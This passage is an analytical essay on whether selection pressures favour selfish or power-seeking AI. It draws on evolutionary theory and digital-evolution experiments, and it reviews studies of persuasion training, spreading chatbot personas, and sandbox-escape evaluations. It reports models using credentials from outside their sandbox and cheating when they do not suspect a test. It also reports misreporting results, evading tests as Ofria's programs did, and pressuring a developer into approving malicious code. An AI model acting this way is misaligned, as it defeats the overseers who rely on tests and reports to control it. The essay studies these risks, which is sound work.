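The claim about selfishness does have a sound basis in theory. Suppose 100 AI agents can help one another. Helping costs an agent 1 unit of fitness and gives 4 units to another agent picked at random. If half the agents help, their average fitness from these exchanges is:

helpers: 4 × 49/99 − 1 ≈ 0.98

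others: 4 × 50/99 ≈ 2.02

Agents that don't help leave more copies than helpers do, whatever the initial mix, so helpers eventually disappear. Selection therefore makes the whole population worse off, since every agent would get 3 units if all of them helped, and none gets anything once the helpers have gone. Fisher's theorem does not prevent this decline, because each agent's fitness depends on what the others do.

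Cooperation can evolve only if the benefits of helping return to helpers or to copies of them. Hendrycks reviews the main mechanisms that make this happen in nature and argues that most will fail between AI systems and people.

### Kinship

Helping can spread if the help goes to relatives, who are likely to carry the same trait. The biologist William Hamilton published the condition in 1964:

*rb* > *c*

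Here *c* is the fitness the helper loses, *b* is the fitness the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. If the helper loses 1 unit of fitness and the recipient gains 4, relatedness must be above 1/4 for selection to favour helping.

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule on simulated robots. Each robot's "genes" determined the 33 connections in its small neural network. Groups of eight robots looked for food items and pushed them to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward, *c*, or give a reward of *b* to the other seven to share. The researchers varied relatedness, *r*, by filling the groups with different numbers of clones. They ran 500 generations of selection in 20 separate populations for each of 25 combinations of *r* and *c*/*b*.

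When relatedness (*r*) was 0.75 and the cost-to-benefit ratio (*c*/*b*) was 0.25, each unit of cost to a robot brought 0.75 × 4 = 3 units of benefit to copies of its genes, and sharing became common. When the two values were swapped, each unit of cost brought only 0.25/0.75 ≈ 0.33 units of benefit, and sharing became rare. When *r* equalled *c*/*b*, sharing stayed near its starting level of one half on average, but populations diverged. Hamilton's rule predicted the outcome for every combination of *r* and *c*/*b*, although the robots could not recognise relatives or remember past encounters.

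The rule does not depend on biological families either. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the rule's general form covers similarity from any cause, including "greenbeard" mechanisms, by which carriers of a trait recognise one another. An AI version would be an instruction that makes agents use a certain phrase in their messages and help any other agent that uses it.

Hendrycks correctly argues that kinship will not protect people, who are more closely related to cows than to AI systems. People do not carry copies of an AI agent's instructions, so their relatedness to it is effectively zero, and kin selection cannot favour helping them at any cost to the agent. Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards, as requiring the cost-benefit ratio to exceed relatedness, but the correct rule leads to the same conclusion.

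Hendrycks also expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another over people. That is less certain, because relatedness is relative to the rest of the population. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives a common measure:

*R* = (*Q* − *Q̄*)/(1 − *Q̄*)

*Q* is the probability that the helper and the recipient carry the same version of the trait, and *Q̄* is the probability for two random members of the population. If two random AI agents have a 90% chance of sharing a version, their relatedness is zero even though they are very alike. Two exact copies have *Q* = 1 and so *R* = 1. For a pair with only an 85% chance, *R* is −0.5, and selection could favour agents that harm each other. Kinship therefore gives an agent a reason to help its close copies, including against other AI lineages, but it does not by itself unite AI systems against people.

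### Reciprocity

Unrelated individuals can also gain by returning favours. In the simplest models, this works if the probability that the same two individuals will meet again exceeds *c*/*b*. When help goes to those with a good reputation, the probability of knowing someone's reputation must exceed *c*/*b*. With a cost *c* of 1 and a benefit *b* of 4, both thresholds are 25%.

Hendrycks accepts that AI systems about as capable as people might cooperate with people on these terms. He expects this to end when AI systems become far more capable, because people would then have little to offer them. People rarely cooperate with ravens for the same reason.

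The comparison with ravens leaves out that people own the data centres, pay for the electricity and decide which systems to run. While they do, an AI system's fitness depends heavily on their goodwill, even if it is far more capable than they are. This part of Hendrycks's argument would be much stronger if AI systems ran the power stations and chip factories and decided which systems to copy.

Reputation is a weaker safeguard, because an owner can restart an agent under a new name within minutes. If only 20% of customers can find out how an agent behaved before, the probability is below the 25% threshold, and the agent will lose more from good conduct than it gains.

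### Competition between groups

Groups of cooperators can outgrow other groups, as the company with fewer credit-claiming agents did in the earlier example. In a standard model in which selection is weak and groups rarely split, cooperation can evolve this way if:

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

Here, *n* is the largest size a group can reach and *m* is the number of groups. For 20 groups of up to ten agents, the benefit must be more than 1.5 times the cost. For five companies with up to 1,000 agents each, it must be more than 201 times. Group selection is therefore likely to be weak in a market with a few large companies.

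Hendrycks raises two other problems. Groups that include people will lose to groups made up only of AI systems, unless the people contribute something. Selection between groups can also produce kindness within them and hostility towards outsiders, as in chimpanzees, which often help members of their own troop and attack others.

The law partly determines whether people add something to a group. If only a person can own a company, sign its contracts and go to prison for its frauds, a group without people cannot do business legally. Hendrycks warns that selection would push against artificial requirements of this kind. A company could satisfy such a law without giving people much control by keeping one human director to sign whatever its AI systems proposed.

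### Enforcement

Cooperation between species is the closest natural parallel to cooperation between people and AI systems, and it seldom relies on kinship. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, reviewed cooperation at every level from genes to societies and found that it often relies on mechanisms that suppress selfish behaviour. They note that kin selection is powerless between unrelated partners. One of their examples is a stretch of DNA that copies itself within the genome of fruit flies and harms the flies. American fly populations evolved a way to silence it in under 40 years.

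An enforcer does not need to be clever. Certain bacteria live in plant roots and supply the plant with nitrogen. According to *Sharing the sandbox*, bacteria that supply too little receive less oxygen and fewer nutrients. The plant can do this without reasoning about the bacteria because it controls what they need.

Denison and Muller argue in *Maintaining Cooperation* that, in general, cooperation between species lasts only if individuals that fail to cooperate have fewer descendants, on average, than those that cooperate. Sanctions or strict mutual dependence can bring this about. For AI systems, the equivalent condition is that those that harm people leave fewer copies than those that do not. People can meet this condition as long as they control the computers and can tell which systems caused the harm.

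Hendrycks considers enforcement more promising than kinship or reciprocity, and proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which many AI systems, with human help, band together against any that try to seize power. Hendrycks also points out that the arrangement fails if one system is stronger than all the others combined, and that the enforcers might collude against people.

Human societies have a similar problem with their police. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, 2023) notes that enforcers powerful enough to punish wrongdoers may also be powerful enough to take resources from their clients and do nothing in return. It shows that a reputation system can solve this, because enforcers can then police one another and sanction those that fail to punish. This could also work for AI enforcers if they depended on their reputation among people. If they depended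 only on their reputation among other AI systems, the same arrangement could protect those systems but not people.

### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, asked why Hendrycks had relied on verbal arguments when biology and economics have many formal models. Cowen wanted a model in which people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and can offer AI systems contracts, as an employer does with staff.

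In economics, a contract can align the interests of an employer and a worker who is indifferent to risk by giving the worker all of the project's gains and losses. A worker who dislikes risk will want some guaranteed pay and will then put in less effort, though often still a fair amount. Cowen adds that people would stop investing in AI systems that did no work, which would also be a form of selection.

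Such contracts work only if the AI system responds to payment and the employer can measure what it wants. Hendrycks gives several examples of bad measures, and Cowen doubts two of them. In one, a dog pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks for rescuing them. In the other, a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi led people to breed them. A third is stronger because it involves an AI system. Its designers rewarded it for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and it went in circles hitting the same three. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored higher than agents that followed the course.

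People's preferences are easy to include in a small model. Suppose a selfish variant competes with a well-behaved one. The selfish variant earns a fraction *g* more copies by getting better results, but in each generation people catch and withdraw a fraction *d* of them. The well-behaved variant earns a fraction *p* more copies because people like it. In each generation, the ratio of selfish to well-behaved copies is multiplied by:

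(1 + *g*)(1 − *d*)/(1 + *p*)

The selfish variant spreads if this is above 1. The table shows four cases in which selfishness improves results by 10%.

| Selfish copies caught (*d*) | Extra copies from being liked (*p*) | Growth in the ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | × 1.045 | Selfish variant spreads |
| 15% | 0% | × 0.935 | Selfish variant declines |
| 5% | 5% | × 0.995 | Selfish variant declines |
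| 2% | 5% | × 1.027 | Selfish variant spreads |

Even a mild preference for well-behaved systems can reverse the outcome, which supports Cowen, but it can flip back if systems get slightly better at hiding bad behaviour, as Hendrycks would argue. Verbal arguments cannot settle the question because the answer depends on small differences between quantities that are hard to measure. They also give little support to a probability of doom above 80%, the figure that Cowen's post on Marginal Revolution attributes to Hendrycks.

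The model treats *d* as fixed, but selection would tend to lower it, because the variants people are least likely to catch leave the most copies. Harris's result on deception describes the extreme case in which evaluators never learn. Hendrycks draws a parallel with human societies, which have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because many people behave well when they expect punishment and badly when they don't. Better detection would raise *d*, so the outcome also depends on whether detection improves faster than concealment.

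### Selection for usefulness

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, disagrees with Hendrycks and concludes that the way AI is selected makes it "the opposite of selfish, dominant, or competitive". Living things have to maintain themselves and compete for resources, so natural selection has given them drives to do so. AI systems instead produce things for people, who select them for usefulness. The trait to worry about is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Chatbots that agreed with users' delusions have already contributed to psychosis and suicides.

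Hendrycks also expects selection to favour sycophancy, because a system can spread by being useful or merely appearing useful. Heylighen predicts the same behaviour but classifies it differently, calling a flattering chatbot submissive. If selfishness means spreading at the expense of others, a chatbot that gains users by feeding their delusions is selfish, even though it never tries to dominate anyone.

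Heylighen is right that selection for usefulness does not directly favour systems that dominate their users, but a system that is useful to one person can still harm another. An army may want an AI system that is completely obedient and very good at taking territory, and a fraudster may want one that is good at deceiving pensioners. An AI system's lack of inner drives is also limited reassurance, because Spiegelman's RNA molecules had none and the faster copiers still displaced the slower ones in the test tube.

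### Spreading without seeking power

In AI systems, as in livestock, spreading and gaining power can come apart.

| AI system | Does it leave or keep more copies? | Does it gain access or resources beyond its task? |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap, accurate translation model | Yes, because people find it useful | No |
| A payroll system that many other programs rely on | Yes, because replacing it is expensive | No |
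| A coding agent that keeps old passwords and so finishes jobs faster | Yes, if managers reward speed and do not check | Yes |
| The same agent in a company with regular security audits | No, because the company removes it | Yes |

Hendrycks accepts in an appendix that selfishness does not entail power-seeking or even self-preservation. A selfish agent may give up resources to copy itself, or sacrifice itself to save its copies. Elephants evolve to be much smaller and less powerful where there are no predators.

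Power-seeking spreads among AI systems when extra access improves the results that get a system copied, people rarely notice or punish the behaviour, and copies inherit it. It also spreads when systems have to obtain their own resources. On hijacked servers, for example, every new copy needs another computer, so a lineage can grow only by taking over more computers.

People could lose some control even if no AI system seeks power. Hendrycks compares an AI system that is easy to turn off with one that is tightly integrated into daily operations. People will turn off the first kind more often, so the second kind accumulates. The payroll system in the table seeks nothing, but a company that can't pay its staff without it will hesitate to switch it off, even after finding a serious fault.

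### Two other routes to power-seeking

AI systems could also come to seek power without any competition between copies. According to *instrumental convergence*, almost any goal gives a system that can plan well a reason to keep running and acquire resources, even if the system has never been copied. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who summarised the idea as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face fit this account better than an evolutionary one, because access seemed to serve their aim of finding out how the evaluation was scored.

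Boudry objects that "goal" means different things for animals and AI systems. Animals have lasting drives tied to their own survival, whereas AI systems have narrow targets that apply only in a particular context, and do nothing without a request. One reader replied that AI agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period is doubling roughly every seven months. That weakens the objection, because a longer task gives an agent more opportunities to benefit from extra access, even if it stops when the task ends.

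Heylighen objects that a system that single-mindedly maximises one quantity could not exist, because no possible computer could evaluate every outcome in the real world. But instrumental convergence does not require perfect calculation. Travellers, for example, take spare cash without working out everything that might go wrong, because money is useful in many situations.

Hendrycks contrasts instrumental convergence with *fitness convergence*. If AI systems could rewrite their own values, those that valued only their own spread would outcompete the others until no others remained. This could happen in an ecosystem that nobody controls. But where people do the copying, a system can spread very well without valuing its own spread, as cattle have, and few people would buy a system that openly valued nothing else.

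The AI researcher Paul Christiano described another route in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Training searches through an enormous number of policies, or ways of turning inputs into actions, and keeps those that score well. Some of these policies may seek influence. A sophisticated influence-seeking policy would try to score well so that people would keep and use it. Training might therefore preserve it as readily as a policy that simply tries to do the task. After release, such systems could keep behaving well until a crisis gave them more to gain by stopping, and many might then fail at once.

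This is selection too, but it acts on patterns of behaviour inside a model during training, so it needs no rival companies or market. A wide enough search might come across selfish aims by accident, which would answer Boudry and Friederich's point that a system must already have such aims before it can hide them. Whether this happens often in real training is an empirical question that depends on how common deceptive policies are and how easily they can be distinguished from honest ones during training.

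The routes can combine. A system might start keeping extra passwords because they help with its tasks, or because training happened to produce the habit. Selection would then affect how common the habit becomes. An assessor who finds a power-seeking agent should therefore ask separately where the behaviour came from and whether agents with it leave more copies than agents without it.

### When the argument goes through

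Hendrycks's argument works for some populations of AI systems and not for others. It goes through if these conditions hold together:

- Copies inherit the harmful trait, and it earns a system more copies than it loses through sanctions, withdrawals and departing customers.
- The people who choose what to copy cannot see the harm, do not suffer from it, or cannot afford to act on it while their rivals do not.
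- Nobody is both able and willing to withdraw the trait from the whole population.
- The trait makes the systems hard to correct or switch off, either because they resist or because people have come to depend on them.

The first three conditions are enough for a harmful trait to spread, but loss of control also requires the fourth. A closed coding assistant that deletes its customers' files will probably fail the first condition, because customers notice and the provider can change every copy. A flattering chatbot may meet the first two because its users enjoy the flattery, but its provider can still retrain it. Military agents in an arms race could meet all four if each side believed it would lose by holding back. A verifiable agreement to hold back would remove that pressure, even if the agents stayed the same.

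## What has evolved in digital populations and under market competition

Parasites, cheats and programs that hid their abilities from a test have all evolved in small artificial worlds in software. The designers of those worlds supplied the means of copying, so the relevance of these results to today's AI depends on what the designers built in. Experiments with language models are closer to the real market but cover far fewer generations.

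### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held short programs, around 1990. He wrote the first program by hand, in 80 instructions. To reproduce, it found the start and end of its own code, reserved an equal length of free memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and set the copy running. The system gave every program turns on the processor and occasionally changed a stored or copied instruction at random. When memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest first, though errors moved a program closer to deletion. Nobody scored the programs or chose among them.

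One mutant that spread had only 45 instructions and had lost its copying code. It reproduced by finding that code in a neighbour and running it. Given equal processor time, copying 45 instructions takes little more than half as long as copying a host's 80, so these parasites multiplied while hosts were plentiful. Once they had crowded out most of the hosts, they had little copying code left to run, and their numbers fell.

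Hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites. Next came hyper-parasites, which exploited the fact that parasites ran other programs' code. A parasite that ran a hyper-parasite's code ended up copying the hyper-parasite. Some later programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats evolved that exploited those groups. Boudry also counts deception among the results of this kind of digital evolution.

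One of Tierra's rules made parasites possible, although Ray did not write one himself. Programs could read and run one another's code but could not change it. Without that rule, the 45-instruction mutant would have died without offspring. Ray had also supplied an ancestor that could already copy itself, a source of mutations and a shortage of space. Tierra therefore shows that selection can find ways of exploiting others that no one designed, given working replicators with access to one another's code, but it does not show how replicators get started.

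Selection in Tierra favoured only success at copying, not ability for its own sake. Shorter programs copied faster, so some lineages that needed no host shrank to 22 instructions.

### Avida

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began work on Avida in 1993. Its programs also copy themselves with occasional errors, but each has its own protected memory. Researchers can reward a program with extra processing time for performing logical operations on numbers supplied by the system. Programs still spread by copying themselves faster than others, but the researchers choose what makes copying faster.

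In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. They started 50 populations with a program that could copy itself but not perform logic operations, and rewarded nine such operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest was checking whether two numbers match at each binary digit, and programs that could do this evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. The researchers then ran another 50 populations in which only the hardest operation earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them. Its evolution depended on the rewards for simpler operations, although no one had specified how a program should perform any of the operations.

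Avida's programs couldn't run their neighbours' code, so researchers had to add a way for parasites to infect hosts. In a 2014 study, Luis Zaman and colleagues let a parasite enter any host that performed at least one operation the parasite also performed, and take much of the host's processing time. Hosts could escape by changing which operations they performed. Populations that evolved alongside parasites came to perform more complex operations than populations without them.

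Another of Ofria's experiments is a warning for anyone who selects AI systems by testing them. Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent did. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise.

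The test had always supplied the same input numbers. Programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main population. Programs then evolved to perform the rewarded operations only some of the time, at random, so a few passed by luck and ran fast afterwards. Ofria succeeded by tracking copying rates in the main population and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors.

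After the deletions, the only fast copiers left were those that the test could not detect. Nothing in these programs represented a tester or a plan to fool one.

We cannot tell from either system how quickly this would happen among deployed AI systems. The programs in both were tiny, a generation took a fraction of a second, and copying was the one thing every successful program did. Müller and colleagues point out that language models have also copied themselves in tests, but this is not yet evolution, because copying alone does not meet Lewontin's conditions.

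### Language models trained to win an audience

A company can make a model more persuasive by training it on whatever customers respond to, without waiting for the market to eliminate less persuasive models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what else changes when a developer does this.

Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model produced two drafts. Twenty simulated people then each commented on both drafts and chose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all twenty people, using a different personal profile for each.

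The researchers trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they trained a model on the draft that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then compared each trained model with its untrained original on new items, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in the models' output. People checked GPT-4o's judgements for accuracy.

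The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means that the audience chose the trained and untrained models equally often.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Harmful content | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
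| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts increased in both models. Of the ten combinations of model and harm, only disinformation in Llama's posts decreased. The increases occurred even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

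Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% rise in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is in percentage points above an even split, while the deception figure is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about one extra false pitch in every 300. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the corresponding figures for elections come from different models, so neither pair shows both changes in the same model.

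The rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about one post in 60 to one in 21, is more serious. Some of the errors were small. In one, a news story reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model's post gave the number as 80.

### How much of the change the audience caused

The audience's choices cannot account for all of that rise. If 2% of drafts contain an invented fact, and these drafts beat accurate ones 60% of the time, they will make up about 2.4% of the winners. Even if they won every time, they would make up just under 4%, because each winner is chosen from a pair. A model that learned to write exactly like the winners could therefore at most double its rate of invented facts.

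Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose 2.4-fold with rejection fine-tuning and 2.9-fold with text feedback. Something in the training must have added to the effect. The models may have learned a livelier style that tends to include invented details, or fine-tuning may have made a small model less accurate. This part of the change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

The sales results also suggest that dishonesty can be a side effect of training. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen made false product claims 57% more often, but its win rate was only 50.1%, so it had not become noticeably more persuasive. Training another copy on randomly chosen drafts would show how much of the dishonesty comes from fine-tuning alone. Comparing the win rates of dishonest and honest drafts would measure selection directly.

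El and Zou checked their simulated customers against real people. Participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after it was trained with text feedback, and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated customers. Chance would rarely produce so large a preference, so the gain in persuasion was real, but this doesn't show that false claims caused it, since 97% of the trained model's pitches contained none.

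The experiment also leaves out most of what punishes a dishonest seller. No simulated customer received the product, returned it, wrote a bad review or complained to a regulator. In the small model of a selfish variant competing with a well-behaved one, this corresponds to a detection rate of zero. El and Zou argue that such dishonesty usually harms the public rather than the company, which pays only if a court finds it liable. That is plausible for disinformation, whose victims may never have dealt with the company. Another of their examples is a false claim that a Garmin smartwatch case is made of silicone, which a customer can catch more easily.

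El and Zou's models also went through only one round of training, in a breeder scenario where the researchers decided which drafts to keep. The experiment is good evidence that selecting for an audience's approval can make a model less honest when nobody checks the facts. It can't show whether dishonesty would keep increasing, level off or provoke a reaction from customers. *Evolving Deception* came closer to answering that, because its agents went through repeated rounds of revision.

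### Personas that spread through users' posts

In the spring of 2025, some chatbots began to present themselves to users as newly awakened beings. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand and found a recurring sequence. Users reported having "awakened" a persona, usually in ChatGPT running OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then posted long mystical texts that the chatbot had written, often about spirals, and stopped posting about their earlier interests. Many went on to spread material that helped others produce similar personas.

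This material included *seeds*, short prompts meant to bring out a persona of this kind in someone else's chatbot. *Spores* were longer records of a particular persona, which let its user restore it in a new conversation or move it to another company's model. Users also published manifestos, many with the stated purpose of getting into the training data of future models.

Lopez calls many of these personas parasitic because they reinforced users' false beliefs and got those users to spread more such personas. Lopez notes that the personas need not intend this, just as a biological parasite need not intend its effects. Some cases seemed harmless or even helpful, and most did not involve psychosis.

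Copying clearly occurred in some of these cases. Lopez found a few transcripts in which the user had started with a seed from elsewhere, and people shared guides to making spores. Variation is also easy to see, since the personas had different names, doctrines and projects. The evidence for heredity is much weaker. Lopez tried several seeds on a newer model, ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a persona of the right general type.

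That result needs to be compared with what other prompts produce. Lopez suspects that almost any model will produce such a persona fairly easily for a user who wants one. If a vague mystical question also works half the time, the seed has transmitted nothing. A better experiment would take seeds from two personas, run each many times in fresh conversations, and have judges who don't know which seed was used match the resulting personas to the originals. If the judges did better than chance, the seeds would be carrying traits from one persona to the next.

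Lopez's observations suggest that much of the resemblance arose without copying. The main themes seemed to have arisen independently in most cases, and some users were upset that others seemed to have stolen insights they had reached with their chatbot. GPT-4o's weights and training are the obvious common cause. Similarly, sibling models on Hugging Face can share a phrase that none of them inherited, because the same software generated their documentation.

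The timing also fits a common cause. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next few months and a sudden increase at the start of April. A pattern that spread only from user to user would normally build up from a few sources, whereas a change to the model could affect people everywhere at once. Lopez suspects an update OpenAI released on March 27. The pattern became less common in August, after OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

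A search of public Reddit posts is also biased toward personas that get their users to post often, because it misses those that keep their users talking in private. The personas in Lopez's sample would therefore look unusually good at spreading even if they were a tiny, unrepresentative minority. Showing selection would require counting how many new personas came from each seed, including the seeds that failed.

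Readers of Lopez's post disagreed about whether "parasite" was a useful description. One objected that describing Christianity as a text that infects people would leave out that they spread it mainly because they believe it. On this view, people who thought they were helping a trapped, sentient being would naturally post on its behalf. Another reader replied that the claims could spread the same way whether or not they were true. The first answered that predicting which claims will spread still requires an account of human psychology.

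These positions are compatible. A seed's readers are part of its environment, so their beliefs affect its fitness. Personas that claim to be suffering may spread because people are kind. Lopez adds that a sense of special importance, which the chatbots encouraged, also motivated many users. An assessor would need to know which motive mattered more before predicting what kind of seed would do well next.

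*Persona Parasitology*, a later analysis, treats the parasite comparison as a source of testable predictions. One such prediction could be that, if selection is shaping these texts, seeds that circulate widely will come to harm their users more, on average, than spores kept for private use. A seed that spreads through public posts can keep spreading after its first user has become exhausted and left, while a private spore lasts only as long as its user wants it. If the personas are only a tendency of one model, there is no reason to expect this difference in harm.

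The same episode includes a better-documented effect on fitness, though for the model's weights and not the seeds. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, many users protested, and the company brought it back within days. Their attachment to the model gained it more computing time, which makes it self-propagating in the broad sense that includes human choices. Many may simply have preferred its style.

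### Selection against leaving the sandbox

Developers also select against traits they don't want. Agents often work in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. When Anthropic tested its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested.

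*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation of this kind. Siren gives a model a routine task in a flawed sandbox and puts something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never give permission to leave.

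Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Use without reasonable authorisation fell from 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

Little of this change came from competition between released models. Anthropic redesigned the newer ones by training them differently. But reinforcement learning selects among a model's possible behaviours, and a company can also select among candidate models before a release. In either case, the developer can act only on the behaviour it measures.

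AI companies' selection against misbehaviour may have worked. Anthropic thinks that training examples and practice environments that taught models to respect boundaries may have contributed, but 杨 reports that the company has not fully established the cause. Boudry would expect this result, since he thinks AI companies reliably select against misbehaviour. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition to release new models also gives companies a reason to build better alignment tools, and that models have been scoring better on alignment tests. Those scores are good evidence only if models behave the same way outside the tests.

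The other reading is that training favoured models that recognise tests and behave well in them, as in Ofria's experiment. Evidence that models recognise tests comes from Anthropic's own audits, in which investigators examine a model's internal activity as well as its words. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction.

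If Mythos 5.2 never misused outside resources when it recognised a test, and otherwise behaved exactly like Mythos 5, it would have to recognise the test in about 92% of scenarios (1 − 3.1/39) to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. If it recognised only 43% of them, and still never misused resources in those, its rate in the rest would be about 5.4% (3.1/0.57), still far below 39%. However, the 43% comes from a different set of tests, and a sandbox with an obvious hole and a tempting password beside it may be much easier to recognise.

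Recognition alone would not produce good behaviour either. Anthropic had already found that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested, some of which the model did not state. Its analysis of the model's internal activity also indicated that Mythos 5 recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressions while taking them.

Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. One model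 could thus use suspicion of a test to justify an attack, while another could refrain from theft because of it, so a rise in suspicion alongside a fall in misuse does not show that one caused the other.

Anthropic and the UK institute had disagreed about a similar improvement before Mythos 5.2 came out. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they differed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the evaluation.

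### Telling the two readings apart

The most direct method is to change what the model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempts models to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

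This is relevant to Mythos because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Being told about a test strongly affected the newer version but hardly affected the older one. Even without the line about the test, the newer version cheated less, at 34% against 57%. Better training could explain this difference, but the newer version could also have guessed in some of those runs that it was in a test.

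In a wider set of tempting tasks, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, and some of its reports gave numbers materially different from those in its code. peralice concluded from this task that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that at least some of the improvement is limited to situations that look like traps.

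The two readings also make different predictions about other checks.

| Check | If training removed the habit | If training favoured recognising tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that it is in a test | Misuse changes little | Misuse falls sharply |
| Make the scenario look more like ordinary work | Misuse changes little | Misuse rises |
| Suppress the internal activity that goes with suspecting a test | Misuse changes little | Misuse rises |
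| Examine records of real work in sandboxes with accidental flaws | Misuse is about as rare as in tests | Misuse is more common than in tests |

The newest models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of Siren's scenarios. A model that avoided everything a tester might mark down would have little reason to do so. That favours the first reading, unless such models treat taking something as an offence but looking outside as acceptable.

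Some of the reaching beyond the sandbox may have been a reasonable response to unclear rules. When Anthropic's instructions described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, the rate fell by 68% to 96%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, it fell to about 2% or less. The instructions greatly changed the model's behaviour without changing its weights, which are what it would pass on to its descendants. A company that used only clearly worded tests would see little difference between a model that respects boundaries by default and one that respects them only when told.

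A mixture of the two readings fits the evidence better than either alone, but the share of each is still unknown. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model reasons that everything around it is simulated. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is much weaker evidence, and records of real work could show whether the good behaviour continues there. Ofria, too, controlled copying rates only after measuring them in the population where the programs actually ran.

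## Deciding whether the population is a collective agent

Ofria's programs behaved well in the test environment and copied themselves quickly outside it, but the population was not literally trying to get round Ofria's controls. To do that, it would have had to be a collective agent, with goals and beliefs of its own, that could study a new control and plan a way past it. Ofria's population got past a control only when mutation happened to produce a program that could.

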